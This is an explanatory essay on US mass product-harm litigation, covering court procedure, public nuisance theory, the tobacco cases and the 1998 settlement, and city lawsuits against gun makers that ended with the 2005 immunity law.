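# Why Most Mass Product-Harm Lawsuits Fail and What That Predicts for AI

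## What is mass product-harm litigation, and what counts as winning?

In mass product-harm litigation, many victims, or governments acting for them, bring civil suits against the makers of a widely sold product over harm across a whole population. In the United States, the products have included cigarettes, handguns, subprime mortgages, lead paint, opioid painkillers, fossil fuels and social media. Plaintiffs have begun to bring similar suits over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Related lawsuits over one product or industry make up a campaign. In *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023), the law professor Leslie Kendrick put the number of opioid suits above three thousand.

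A plaintiff sues a defendant for money, or for a court order that the defendant change what it does. Some plaintiffs are injured people or their families. Others, called surrogate plaintiffs, are states, cities or tribes that sue over harm to their residents or over their own resulting costs, such as the medical bills of people on public insurance.

### From complaint to verdict

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which, according to the U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the plaintiff describes the injury, says how the defendant caused it and asks the court for a remedy. The defendant often replies with a motion to dismiss. Chicago-Kent College of Law describes this as an argument that the law doesn't recognize the plaintiff's claim, and the case continues only if the judge rules for the plaintiff. At this stage the judge takes the alleged facts as true. If a city alleges that a gun maker supplied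 reckless dealers and that criminals then shot people, the judge decides only whether a maker that did so could be liable to the city.

A plaintiff who loses that argument rarely sees the company's files, because those come out in the next stage, discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and witnesses answer questions under oath. The defendant can then try again to stop the case by arguing that the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. If that fails too, a jury (or a judge sitting alone) hears the case, and the plaintiff must show that the defendant is more likely than not responsible. The loser can appeal. Appeal judges work from the trial record and mostly review points of law, so a verdict that rests on a novel legal theory is much less secure than it first appears.

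Either side can offer a settlement at any point, and very few cases reach trial. Federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and 1,681 of them (0.4%) reached trial, according to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. The share was 4.3% in 1990. Trials are similarly rare in state courts for this kind of case. The Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group, reports that juries resolved between 0% and 2.27% of product liability cases in 2024, excluding three outlier states.

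Injury suits from all over the country also tend to end up before one judge. Since 1968 a panel of federal judges has been able to send cases that share questions of fact to a single court for pretrial work, a procedure called multidistrict litigation. Its purpose is to avoid duplicate discovery and conflicting rulings and to save resources, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (2019). Each plaintiff keeps a separate case, and a case that survives pretrial is supposed to return to its original court for trial, but hardly any do. The Panel's *Statistical Analysis of Multidistrict Litigation* counts 1,309,868 centralized cases up to September 2025, of which 17,678 went back for trial and 1,095,072 ended in the pretrial court. The largest open proceeding, over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder, had 68,914 cases pending in August 2026, according to the Panel's *MDL Statistics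 Report* (2026), and one judge trying one case a week would need about 1,300 years to hear them all.

Judges often hold bellwether trials, in which a few representative cases go before a jury and both sides use the verdicts to estimate what the other cases are worth. *Bellwether Trials in MDL Proceedings* (Whitney, 2019), a guide for judges, cautions that the method does not suit every proceeding. *Bellwether Trials*, from Stanford's Rhode Center, raises the concern that it is unfair to value untried claims by the results of other people's cases.

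Figures on how many cases close or go to trial don't show who won, because a case that closes before trial may have been dismissed, withdrawn or settled for money. One large proceeding can also dominate a national total. Federal courts closed 162,125 suits in the main category of state-law personal injury in fiscal 2025 and tried 115 of them, according to the U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. In the same year, the Northern District of Florida alone closed about 147,000 centralized cases, which probably account for most of that total. Centralized cases don't always end in payment either. Of 48 multidistrict proceedings that closed over two years, 22 ended in settlement, according to data from the analytics firm Verisk cited in Insurance Business's *MDL wave poised to reshape 2026 casualty landscape*.

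### What the plaintiff has to prove

Four legal theories do most of the work, and lawyers usually plead several at once.

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a real injury as a result. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the conduct was a proximate cause, meaning it was connected closely enough to the harm for the law to hold the defendant responsible. An intervening wrongdoer, such as a criminal whose act comes between the product and the injury, often breaks that connection.

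Product liability is the maker's or seller's responsibility for a defective design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning. A plaintiff has to prove the defect and show that it caused the plaintiff's own injury. Plaintiffs often don't have to prove carelessness, at least for manufacturing faults. Mass campaigns have difficulty proving a defect because many harmful products, such as cigarettes and guns, work as intended. Defendants can also shift attention to the user's own behavior. Kendrick describes how Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, dwelt on the failings of the addicted people who sued it.

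Consumer-protection law consists mostly of state statutes against unfair or deceptive business practices. The central issue is whether the company misled people or was likely to mislead them. In many states an attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, can win penalties without proving that any identified buyer was harmed, so the state largely avoids the hardest part of an injury case.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, defined public nuisance in its 1979 restatement of American tort law (the law of civil wrongs) as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public." The plaintiff, usually a government, must show that the defendant unreasonably interfered with a right that belongs to the public as a whole. Some courts require more. When Chicago sued gun makers, the Supreme Court of Illinois also looked for proximate cause and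 for the defendant's control over whatever was doing the damage, as Worden, Foley and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Historical Development of Public Nuisance*. They are defense lawyers critical of the theory, but they describe its appeal fairly accurately. The states that used it against cigarette makers could avoid proving that the product was defective or which cigarettes made which smoker ill, and the smokers' own fault was no defense.

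### From blocked roads to products

Public nuisance began in medieval England as a way for the Crown to clear obstructions from roads and rivers. By the mid-1300s it covered smoke from a lime pit that bothered a whole town, and a list of public nuisances from the 1660s includes butchers, bakers and brewers who sold products unfit for human consumption. American states later used it against sewage and smelter fumes. In 1970 William Prosser, the scholar drafting the American Law Institute's restatement of tort law, tried to limit it to criminal interference. Members objected, Prosser resigned, and the final text dropped the restriction. Lawyers were already trying to apply it to products. In 1971 a California court rejected a suit over smog on behalf of more than seven million people in Los Angeles County, with car makers among hundreds of defendants. Schools and towns that sued over asbestos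 in the 1980s and 1990s also lost, and one federal appeals court feared "a monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort." Mississippi sued the cigarette makers in 1994, and by the end of 1998 the industry had agreed to pay the fifty states $246 billion, although the only judge to rule on the nuisance theory, in Texas, had rejected it.

Whether courts should accept these public nuisance suits is disputed. Kendrick defends them, with reservations, as a fallback. Ordinary injury law assumes that regulators do their job, but tobacco and opioid producers knew about risks and played them down while regulation lagged. Private suits against both industries mostly failed. Kendrick argues that a company that creates a risk to the public has the same duty as someone whose car is blocking the road, which is to take reasonable steps to deal with the danger. Kendrick concedes that public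 nuisance will rarely be the best tool, and wants safeguards, including published contracts with outside lawyers and settlement money that goes to the problem the government sued over.

Merrill (2023), in *The New Public Nuisance*, a direct reply to Kendrick, argues that the suits are illegitimate. The definition of public nuisance is so broad that no lawyer could advise a client how to comply with it. It could cover convenience stores, because sugary drinks contribute to juvenile obesity, or phone makers, because of distracted drivers. People disagree about what the public interest requires, and Merrill holds that elected legislatures, or agencies acting under their instructions, should settle such disagreements because courts lack both the authority and the means. Merrill also objects that personal-injury firms do much of the work for a share of the proceeds, which steers the suits toward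 defendants who can pay rather than those most at fault. In the opioid crisis, the suits targeted drug companies and pharmacy chains and mostly left out the doctors who ran "pill mills".

Kendrick and Merrill disagree largely about what it means when a legislature has done nothing. Kendrick sees a possible breakdown, which courts can examine case by case. Merrill argues that inaction gives judges no authority to step in, and that an elected attorney general who could get a share of a settlement is a poor judge of whether the system has failed. Kendrick is more convincing on whether private suits were enough, since their record is bleak. Merrill's point about who gets sued is harder to answer, and Kendrick's safeguards do not really address it.

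A legislature can avoid the democratic objection by writing the nuisance into a statute. New York did this for guns in 2021, making sellers and manufacturers liable if they fail to use reasonable controls against unlawful sales, and California followed in 2022. Mullenix, in *Public Nuisance*, favors letting such statutes and judge-made law develop side by side. Judges remain split. The American Law Institute has retreated, and its 2020 restatement on economic harm excludes products from public nuisance and leaves such cases to product liability.

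### Five ways to win

Oklahoma's opioid case shows why winning is hard to define. The state sued three drug makers. Purdue settled for $270 million and Teva for $85 million. Johnson & Johnson went to trial, and in 2019 a judge ordered it to pay $465 million. Two years later the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out the award, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the company's conduct. Oklahoma lost the case it took to trial, but it had already secured $355 million by settling the same claims against the other two companies.

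There are at least five results that somebody might reasonably call a win:

1. A judgment that survives appeal. Oklahoma's did not. This is the only kind of win that tells later courts the theory is sound.
2. Money paid, usually in a settlement. Mullenix finds evidence that the mere threat of a nuisance claim pushes defendants to settle before trial.
3. Documents disclosed. Discovery in the tobacco cases revealed that the companies knew how dangerous their product was, and no later defeat could make those papers secret again.
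4. Changed business conduct. In 2020 an Illinois court ordered several McDonald's restaurants to enforce mask and distancing rules after workers sued. Change can also go too far: Merrill worries that liability will drive firms to stop selling opioids to patients in severe pain.
5. New law. Kendrick credits environmental nuisance suits with some of the momentum behind the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. Defendants can win this way too, as gun makers did in 2005 when Congress shielded them from most suits over criminal misuse of their products.

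Whether most of these lawsuits fail therefore depends on what one counts. Kendrick says that most of the nuisance suits that copied the tobacco model, over guns, lead paint, carbon emissions and predatory lending, failed, and says much the same of private suits by smokers and opioid users. But the states collected their $246 billion from the same cigarette makers that had beaten most individual smokers, and Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors agreed to a $26 billion opioid settlement. If a thousand claims bring in nothing and one more settles for $1 billion, the failure rate is 99.9%, but the average claim brings in about $1 million. An injured person deciding whether to sue should look at the failure rate, while a company's insurer should look at the average.

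Seven features of a harm, and of the companies behind it, are plausible reasons why some campaigns pay and others don't:

- Traceability: it is easy to tie an injury to one product and one maker.
- No intervening wrongdoer: no criminal or other culprit stands between the product and the injury.
- Concentrated defendants: a few makers, able to pay, account for most of the product.
- Internal documents: the company's own records reveal what it knew and when.
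- A blameless victim or a surrogate plaintiff: the defense cannot put the harm down to the sufferer's choices, or a government sues instead.
- Deception or rule-breaking: the company did something wrong beyond selling a lawful product.
- No statutory immunity: no legislature has barred this class of lawsuit against the industry.

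## Why did cigarette makers win for forty years and then lose?

Cigarettes had several of those seven features from the start. Six major companies dominated the business and could easily afford to pay damages. Cigarettes harmed smokers without any crime by a third party, and the companies misled the public about the risk. Yet for four decades nobody who sued them over smoking collected anything.

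Ira Charles Lowe, a factory worker with lung cancer, filed the first suit against R.J. Reynolds in St. Louis on March 10, 1954. Two months earlier the industry had run a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers, telling smokers that it believed its products did no harm and promising to support research. Lowe later dropped the case. The law professors Engstrom and Rabin (2021), in *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation*, count hundreds of suits from then until the early 1990s and not one plaintiff who prevailed. The exact number is in dispute:

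- A confidential R.J. Reynolds memo listed 127 suits from 1954 to June 1980.
- Rabin, after interviewing lawyers on the cases, estimated 275 to 350 over roughly forty years.
- Lynn Mather, a scholar of trial courts, put the figure above 700 by 1995.
- Peter Pringle, in a book on the litigation, gave 813.

The Reynolds figure is low partly because it stops in 1980, before a burst of new filings. The gap between Rabin and the other two is harder to explain, but plaintiffs received nothing by any of these counts. That was unusual for product liability suits. Levin (1987), in *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation*, cited Rand Corporation analysts who estimated that plaintiffs won nearly half of the suits that went to trial.

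### Culture and cost

Engstrom and Rabin think these suits looked promising on paper, at least before Congress required a warning on every pack from 1966. The companies had sold an addictive, cancer-causing product without telling buyers that it was either. Engstrom and Rabin blame the failures mainly on what they call culture and cost.

Culture helped the cigarette makers because jurors blamed the smoker. Women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, did not know it was dangerous. Smokers had at least heard rumors that cigarettes were harmful, and after 1966 they had the warning label. Defense lawyers argued that the smoker knew the risk and took it, while also arguing that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer. Richard Daynard, a law professor who ran a support group for plaintiffs' lawyers, called this a "heads-I-win, tails-you-lose defense." The two arguments were inconsistent,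 but they matched public opinion, since poll respondents consistently blamed smokers rather than cigarette companies for deaths from smoking.

Plaintiffs answered that nicotine had taken away smokers' choice. Industry lawyers replied that 35 million Americans had quit, most of them without clinical help. The law may have made the addiction argument harder to win. In a 2021 Jotwell review of Engstrom and Rabin's article, Gregory Keating points out that American injury law requires sellers to warn about the danger of addiction but doesn't treat becoming addicted as an injury in itself. Keating thinks it should, because addiction damages a person's control over what they consume, much as a physical disability limits what they can do.

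Cigarette makers deliberately made it expensive to sue them. A 1977 industry memo told lawyers to defend every case vigorously and "refuse to settle any case for any amount." R.J. Reynolds explained in 1980 that if the companies lost or settled even one case, thousands of other claimants would come forward, and paying each of them even a little would be ruinous. So the companies fought each suit as if all the others depended on it, while the smoker's lawyer, often working alone, could expect only one fee.

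Cigarette makers used discovery to drive up plaintiffs' legal costs. One industry lawyer, paraphrasing General Patton, attributed the companies' victories to "making that other son-of-a-bitch spend all of his" money. Company lawyers questioned plaintiffs' neighbors, former spouses and childhood friends. One woman dropped her suits after days of questions, including about her infertility and her adopted son's suicide. The companies disclosed little themselves, and judges usually barred plaintiffs' lawyers from sharing what they did obtain, so each new lawyer had to start from scratch.

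The cost of suing probably ended far more cases than jurors' tendency to blame smokers did. Only about two dozen suits reached trial, and plaintiffs dropped most of the others. The two causes also worked together, since a lawyer who expects the jury to blame the client has less reason to spend heavily on getting to trial. Early individual suits against Purdue Pharma failed for much the same reasons.

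### Cipollone v. Liggett

Rose Cipollone, who had smoked since 1942, and her husband sued Liggett, Philip Morris and Lorillard in August 1983. She died of lung cancer the next year, and he continued the suit. Their lawyers won access to thousands of internal industry documents that no earlier plaintiff had seen. One was a 1972 memo in which an official of the industry's lobbying group praised its strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it."

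The trial lasted four months. The defense called the documents a sideshow and described Rose Cipollone as a well-informed, strong-willed woman who had ignored her husband's pleas to quit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Held Liable in Smoking Death*. In June 1988 the jury found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966 and had broken promises in its advertising, which included the slogan "Just What the Doctor Ordered." The jury cleared all three companies of fraud and conspiracy and assigned Cipollone 80% of the responsibility for her illness.

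Cipollone's estate received nothing because New Jersey does not let a plaintiff who is more than half at fault recover damages, as the Tulane Law Review article *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* explains. It could have collected a fifth of the damages in one of the ten or so states that at the time only reduced them by the plaintiff's share of the blame. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 for the broken advertising promises, the first verdict against a cigarette company over a smoker's death. The three companies then asked the court to make him pay about $235,000 of their expenses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

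He never received the award. In 1990 an appeals court ordered a new trial on several issues, and the case went on to the Supreme Court over preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The companies argued that the federal warning label shielded them from state lawsuits over what they had told smokers. Justice Stevens (1992), in *Supreme Court Rules Cigarette Labeling Act Preempts Some State Tort Law Claims*, concluded that the 1965 labeling law did not block such lawsuits, but that its 1969 replacement blocked most claims over inadequate warnings after 1969. Claims of deliberate deception survived. The 1965 law had looked like a defeat for the industry but helped it by replacing a harsher warning that the Federal Trade Commission was about to impose. Michael Pertschuk, who worked on the bill as a Senate aide, told Levin that the industry "basically wrote the statute."

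The family had mostly won in the Supreme Court, and a second trial was months away. In November 1992 they dropped the case because their lawyers could no longer afford it.

Estimates of what those lawyers spent vary because they measure different things. Marc Edell, who led the case, put the out-of-pocket expenses above $500,000. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1988 that two firms had already put in more than $2 million, counting their lawyers' time. vLex's encyclopedia entry *Tobacco* gives the highest figures, $6.2 million for three plaintiffs' firms and $40 million for the defendants. Even by the lowest estimate, the lawyers would have lost money if they had kept the whole award. If the companies did spend $40 million, that was a hundred times the award, which makes sense only if they were considering all the other suits that a paid verdict would have invited.

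### What changed in the 1990s

Starting in 1993, whistleblowers, including Kentucky paralegal Merrell Williams, released internal documents that showed the companies manipulating nicotine, suppressing health information and aiming advertisements at children. Plaintiffs' lawyers used these documents in two new kinds of lawsuit.

The first was *Castano*, a federal class action filed in Louisiana in March 1994 on behalf of about 90 million people. About sixty law firms put in $100,000 each, and many had gained money and experience from asbestos cases. For the first time, the plaintiffs could match the industry's spending. They sued over addiction rather than cancer, so they did not have to prove what had made each smoker ill. They still lost in 1996, when an appeals court broke up the class because the laws of the fifty states differed too much for one trial.

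Two months after *Castano* began, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued to recover what the state had spent on treating poor smokers. Richard Scruggs, one of Moore's outside lawyers, later explained the strategy to the ABA Journal's *Up in Smoke*. For forty years the companies had denied that cigarettes were dangerous and argued that, if they were, smokers had chosen to smoke. The state had never smoked, so the second argument did not apply to it. The outside lawyers worked for a share of any winnings, which covered much of the cost.

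The states' legal theory was untested, and Engstrom and Rabin note that it was far from clear that a state had a claim separate from its smokers' own. But in 1995 judges in Mississippi and Minnesota refused to dismiss the suits, which gave the states access to the companies' files. The Minnesota case alone produced about 35 million pages. Most states had sued by the summer of 1997.

The industry's united front broke in March 1996, when Liggett, which had about 2% of the market, became the first cigarette company to settle a health suit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Agrees to Settle a Health Suit*. A year later it settled with a group of states and handed over documents, including its lawyers' notes from joint defense meetings with its rivals. The other companies were spending more than $600 million a year on lawyers. They agreed to a $368.5 billion national deal that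 would have given them broad protection from class actions, but Congress never passed the legislation it required. They settled with the four states closest to trial, Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota, for about $40 billion. Only Minnesota's case reached a jury, and the companies settled it during closing arguments.

The documents, the money and the new plaintiffs arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate, though later suits by individual smokers offer some evidence. In 1996 a Florida jury ended the industry's winning streak by awarding $750,000 to Grady Carter, a smoker who had lost half a lung to cancer. Later smokers also had the leaked documents and better-funded lawyers, but by January 2007 the companies had paid judgments in only six individual smoking cases. This suggests that the change of plaintiff mattered most.

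Cost still mattered, as an unusual Florida case shows. In *Engle*, a class action for the state's smokers, a jury awarded $144.8 billion in punitive damages. The Florida Supreme Court threw out the award in 2006 but let class members sue individually without proving again that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive or that the companies had concealed the dangers. This removed much of the most expensive part of each case. By January 2020, Philip Morris had faced 134 such trials, and plaintiffs had won verdicts in 77. In its other smoking cases from 1999 to 2019, the company won 44 of 68 verdicts. Lower costs brought many more cases to trial and seem to have improved plaintiffs' odds, though many Florida jurors still sided with the company.

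The states got money without a jury ever deciding whether their theory was right. The closest thing to a test was the federal government's 1999 fraud suit against the companies. An appeals court ruled that the government could not recover past profits, which eliminated the roughly $289 billion it had originally sought. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired to deceive the public and ordered them to publish corrections, but the government got no money for past harm.

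### The 1998 settlement

In November 1998 the remaining 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest companies and gave up their current and future claims. In exchange the companies agreed to:

- pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years, and go on paying for as long as they sell cigarettes in the United States;
- stop advertising on billboards, using cartoons, putting brand names on merchandise and targeting young people;
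- close the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, which had spread doubt about the science, and limit their lobbying;
- give about $1.5 billion to a new foundation for anti-smoking campaigns;
- release their internal documents and post them online at their own expense.

The document clause worked better than almost anyone expected. The archive holds nearly 15 million documents, and more than a thousand papers, news reports and other publications have used it.

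The states had received about $171 billion by 2025, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General (2025), well short of the headline figure. The scheduled payments were always subject to reductions and offsets, as the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement* notes. The companies could also raise prices to cover the payments. Calvert Crary, a litigation analyst, had told Levin in 1987 that a minor price rise could cover any damages a court might award, and the National Association of Attorneys General's *The Master Settlement Agreement* lists higher cigarette prices among the ways the deal was meant to cut smoking. Smokers therefore probably paid much of the cost, and the people already sick from smoking got nothing from the settlement. Engstrom and Rabin concede that when a government takes the victims' place in any such suit, the courts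 may still deter companies but no longer compensate the injured.

Most people involved expected the states to spend heavily on preventing smoking, but the agreement didn't require it. New York put $700,000 into sprinklers for a public golf course, and North Carolina gave $42 million to tobacco farmers. In fiscal 2026 the states will spend $728.6 million on prevention and helping smokers quit, or 3.4% of their tobacco revenue, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. Federal health officials recommend $3.3 billion.

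That percentage makes the settlement look somewhat worse than it is. Two-thirds of the revenue comes from tobacco taxes and only $7 billion from settlements, according to the group's chart, *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue*. Prevention spending equals about 10% of the settlement money alone. Engstrom and Rabin also mention a fair defense of the states' choices. The states had paid smokers' medical bills with money that could have gone to roads or libraries, so arguably they were free to spend the reimbursement on those things.

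The attorneys general report that cigarette consumption dropped by more than half between 1998 and 2019, and that regular smoking among high school students fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0%. It is unclear how much of this decline the settlement caused, because consumption per adult had already peaked in 1964 and 38 states passed substantial tobacco tax increases between 1988 and 1998.

### Did the lawsuits lead to regulation?

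Engstrom and Rabin argue that lawsuits can help bring about regulation. A suit draws attention to a problem and forces out hidden information, which turns the public against the industry and makes it easier for politicians to act.

Engstrom and Rabin have some striking evidence for the last part. In 1990 Philip Morris ranked second in a *Fortune* survey of the most admired American companies, and by 1999 it had the worst reputation in the country in another survey. *New York Times* coverage of the health risks of smoking surged between Mississippi's suit and the settlement. They caution that much of that coverage concerned new science and secondhand smoke, that pollsters rarely repeated the same question, and that some towns restricted smoking in public with no obvious push from any lawsuit. Timing also weakens their polling evidence on the whole industry. The share of Americans with an unfavorable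 view rose from 58% in 1980 to 75% in 1996, but the state suits began only in 1994, so part of the rise probably came first.

There is better evidence of how regulators used the documents. In February 1994, three months before Mississippi sued, David Kessler, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), announced mounting evidence that cigarette makers controlled nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted. He relied mainly on a document from the *Cipollone* case. When the FDA claimed power over cigarettes in 1996, it based its argument on three decades of internal industry papers, many of which had come out in lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency had overstepped its authority, and Congress didn't grant the power until 2009. The lawsuits clearly gave the FDA its evidence, but it is much harder to show that they led Congress to act.

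## Why did cities lose to gun makers and mortgage lenders?

Chicago sued the gun industry in November 1998, the same month 46 states settled with the cigarette makers. It copied the states' approach by asking the companies to pay the city's costs for policing, ambulances, prosecutions and the treatment of gunshot victims. Cleveland and Baltimore brought similar suits against mortgage lenders in January 2008, when foreclosures were emptying whole streets.

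The states that sued tobacco companies had a shorter chain of causation to prove than these cities did. A smoker buys cigarettes and gets ill, and the state pays the hospital. A gun may pass through a wholesaler, a shop, a buyer with a clean record and a burglar before anybody fires it at a victim. A bad mortgage costs a city money only after the borrower defaults, the lender forecloses, the house stands empty and somebody strips it or sets it on fire.

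Judges call this problem remoteness. The Ohio Supreme Court explained in *Cincinnati v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2002) that a claim can be too remote in two ways. The harm may follow too indirectly from what the company did, or someone else, such as a shooting victim, may have suffered it while the city only pays for the consequences. The tobacco states could easily have lost on that second ground. In 1999 federal appeals courts dismissed suits by union health funds that wanted cigarette makers to reimburse them for treating sick members, but by then the states had settled.

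### Hamilton v. Beretta

In January 1995, before any city sued the gun makers, relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 of them in federal court in New York. Judge Jack Weinstein dismissed the relatives' product liability and fraud claims but let them pursue a claim that the makers had sold their guns carelessly.

The theory usually called negligent distribution avoids the difficulty that a gun used in a murder has worked as intended. The plaintiffs argued that gun makers flooded states with weak gun laws, mostly in the Southeast, knowing that the surplus would reach criminals in places like New York. Some guns moved through straw purchases, in which a person who can legally buy a gun buys it for someone who can't. Others moved through gun shows or licensed dealers who had no shop. The plaintiffs said the makers could have stopped much of this by selling only through real stores,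 training sales staff to spot straw buyers and limiting how many guns one customer could buy.

By the 1999 trial, seven plaintiffs were suing 25 gun makers. The police had recovered only one of the guns, so most of the plaintiffs could not say who had made the weapon. Weinstein let them use market-share liability, under which each producer pays in proportion to its sales when nobody can identify who made the product that caused the harm.

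After four weeks the jury found that 15 of the 25 makers had been careless and that nine of those had helped cause two of the deaths, but it awarded nothing for those deaths. It awarded $4 million, all of it to Stephen Fox, whom a friend had shot and permanently disabled, and to Fox's mother. The friend seems to have bought the gun from the trunk of a car, and nobody had shown that any of the three makers held liable had made it. Each owed only its share of the national handgun market, according to the New York Court of Appeals' *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001): $272,000 for Taurus, $241,000 for Beretta and $9,000 for American Arms, or about 13% of the award in total.

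The gun makers appealed, and the federal appeals court asked New York's highest court to settle two points of state law. In April 2001, that court unanimously decided both in the makers' favor.

The judges held that the makers owed these plaintiffs no duty of care. In New York a company generally has no duty to control what other people do, unless it has a special relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim, as an employer or a landlord does. Here the possible plaintiffs included every victim of gun crime, and the guns had been sold several times before they reached criminals. The judges also rejected market-share liability. They had allowed it for DES, a pregnancy drug that many companies made in identical form, because each company's sales were a fair measure of the risk it had created. Guns differ, and so did the makers' sales practices, so a careful company with large sales would have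 paid more than a reckless one with small sales.

The judges left open that a maker might have a duty to stop supplying distributors that it knew, or had reason to know, were regularly selling into the illegal market. Federal data showed that 1.2% of dealers had sold more than 57% of the crime guns that the government traced to current dealers in 1998. The judges didn't accept this as proof of wrongdoing, since a shop that sells a lot of guns, or that thieves often rob, would also appear often in the traces. The federal firearms bureau didn't share its trace results with makers, and the plaintiffs' own police experts said that makers should not investigate trafficking themselves, because doing so could endanger undercover officers.

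### Cities with better evidence

City police departments could collect the kind of evidence that the *Hamilton* plaintiffs lacked. In Gary, Indiana, an undercover officer would tell a gun shop's clerk that he couldn't legally buy a gun, and a second officer would then buy one for him in front of the clerk. Gary also counted 2,136 handguns that police had recovered from crimes between 1997 and 2000, of which 764 (36%) had come from dealers it was suing, according to the Indiana Supreme Court's *City of Gary v. Smith & Wesson Corp*. Chicago ran similar stings. It also calculated that guns from the distributors it sued turned up in crimes after a median of 834 days, compared with 1,386 days for guns from other distributors. The shorter time suggests that more of the guns from the sued distributors went straight to criminals.

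State supreme courts disagreed about whether this was enough. Cincinnati's suit survived a motion to dismiss in 2002, by four votes to three. The Ohio judges applied the "direct relation" test, which comes from *Holmes* (1992), a US Supreme Court case about stock manipulation. Under *Holmes* a plaintiff's loss must be tied directly to the conduct it complains of, and a loss that merely follows from harm to somebody else is usually too remote. The Supreme Court gave three reasons for this rule:

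- The more indirect a loss is, the harder it is to say how much of it the defendant caused.
- If indirect victims can sue, courts need complicated rules to stop several plaintiffs from collecting for the same harm.
- The people directly injured can usually sue instead.

The Ohio majority thought Cincinnati passed on all three points because police spending and property repairs were easy to calculate, the city was claiming only its own losses, and nobody else could sue for them. The last two arguments are fairly strong, but the first addresses only the total spending. The test requires working out what share of it careless gun sales caused, as opposed to theft, poverty or the drug trade, which is much harder than adding up a police budget.

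Gary won a similar ruling in 2003. The Indiana judges reasoned that public nuisance law shifts a cost from the public to whoever creates it. If gun makers had to pay for foreseeable harm, they could raise prices to cover it, or change how they sold guns if buyers wouldn't pay more.

Chicago lost in 2004, and JURIST's *Illinois Supreme Court dismisses gunmaker lawsuits* (2004) reported that the decision was unanimous. Even taking the city's allegations as true, the judges quickly found that gun makers and distributors had no duty to keep guns away from criminals in Chicago. The dealers were harder to excuse because the stings showed clerks apparently willing to help customers get around the law.

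In *City of Chicago v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2004), the Illinois Supreme Court divided proximate cause into cause in fact and legal cause. A jury might reasonably find that the dealers had contributed to the harm, but the court would not hold them legally responsible for the combined effect of crimes by many people they didn't control. The dealers' lack of control over the guns after the sale was a factor in this analysis but did not defeat the claim by itself. The court added that if these dealers stopped selling guns, criminals would buy from others.

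That last argument would excuse almost anyone in a large market. Any cigarette maker could have said that its customers would otherwise have smoked another brand. The argument works better against a court order, since closing a few shops might achieve little, than against making a careless shop pay damages.

Chicago also faced an obstacle to recovering the more than $433 million in costs it claimed for 1994 to 1998. Many American courts don't let a government recover the cost of ordinary services from whoever made them necessary, reasoning that taxes already spread that cost and legislatures can decide otherwise. In the leading case, Flagstaff, Arizona, failed to make a railroad pay for the emergency response to a derailment. The Illinois judges followed that reasoning. The Ohio judges had declined to apply it to gun makers because a derailment happens once, while the gun makers' alleged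 misconduct was continuous.

Neither Cincinnati nor Gary collected a judgment, and Cincinnati dropped its suit in 2003. Its 2002 court victory now looks like an exception even in Ohio, where the highest court held in 2024 that later legislation had abolished such nuisance claims over products. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business legal group, describes the Ohio judges who ruled for Cincinnati as among the few in the country to have accepted the nuisance theory.

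The suits did lead to one concession. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed with several cities, state attorneys general and the federal housing department to add safety devices and control its dealers more closely. Gun owners boycotted the company, no other large maker followed, and the agreement had little effect.

### The 2005 immunity law

Legislatures protected gun makers. In 1999, while Atlanta's suit was in court, Georgia barred its cities from suing them, according to *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* (2001), a law review note. In October 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), which did the same nationwide.

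Supporters of the law that shields gun companies from many lawsuits said a single large judgment could destroy the industry. Opponents replied that only 57 of the 10 million injury suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved gun companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025). The number of suits is a poor measure of the risk, because one of them could be a city's claim for hundreds of millions of dollars. The report also cites a study that found the law led companies to make and sell more handguns. If that is right, the threat of lawsuits had been limiting supply even while plaintiffs kept losing.

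The law bars anyone from bringing a "qualified civil liability action" in state or federal court, and it required judges to dismiss pending ones immediately. The term covers a suit by any person, including a government, that seeks any kind of remedy for harm from the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun or ammunition. The law protects licensed makers, importers and dealers, ammunition sellers and trade associations.

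Congress allowed six exceptions:

1. A person directly harmed can sue someone convicted of knowingly supplying a gun for a violent or drug-trafficking crime.
2. A victim can sue a seller for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a gun to someone the seller knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. A victim can also sue a seller for negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness in itself.
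3. A victim can sue a maker or seller that knowingly violated a state or federal statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. The examples in the law are falsifying sales records and helping to sell a gun to someone who may not legally have one.
4. A buyer can sue for breach of contract or warranty.
5. An injured person can sue over a defect in design or manufacture. But if someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, the law treats that act as the only proximate cause.
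6. The US Attorney General can enforce the federal gun laws.

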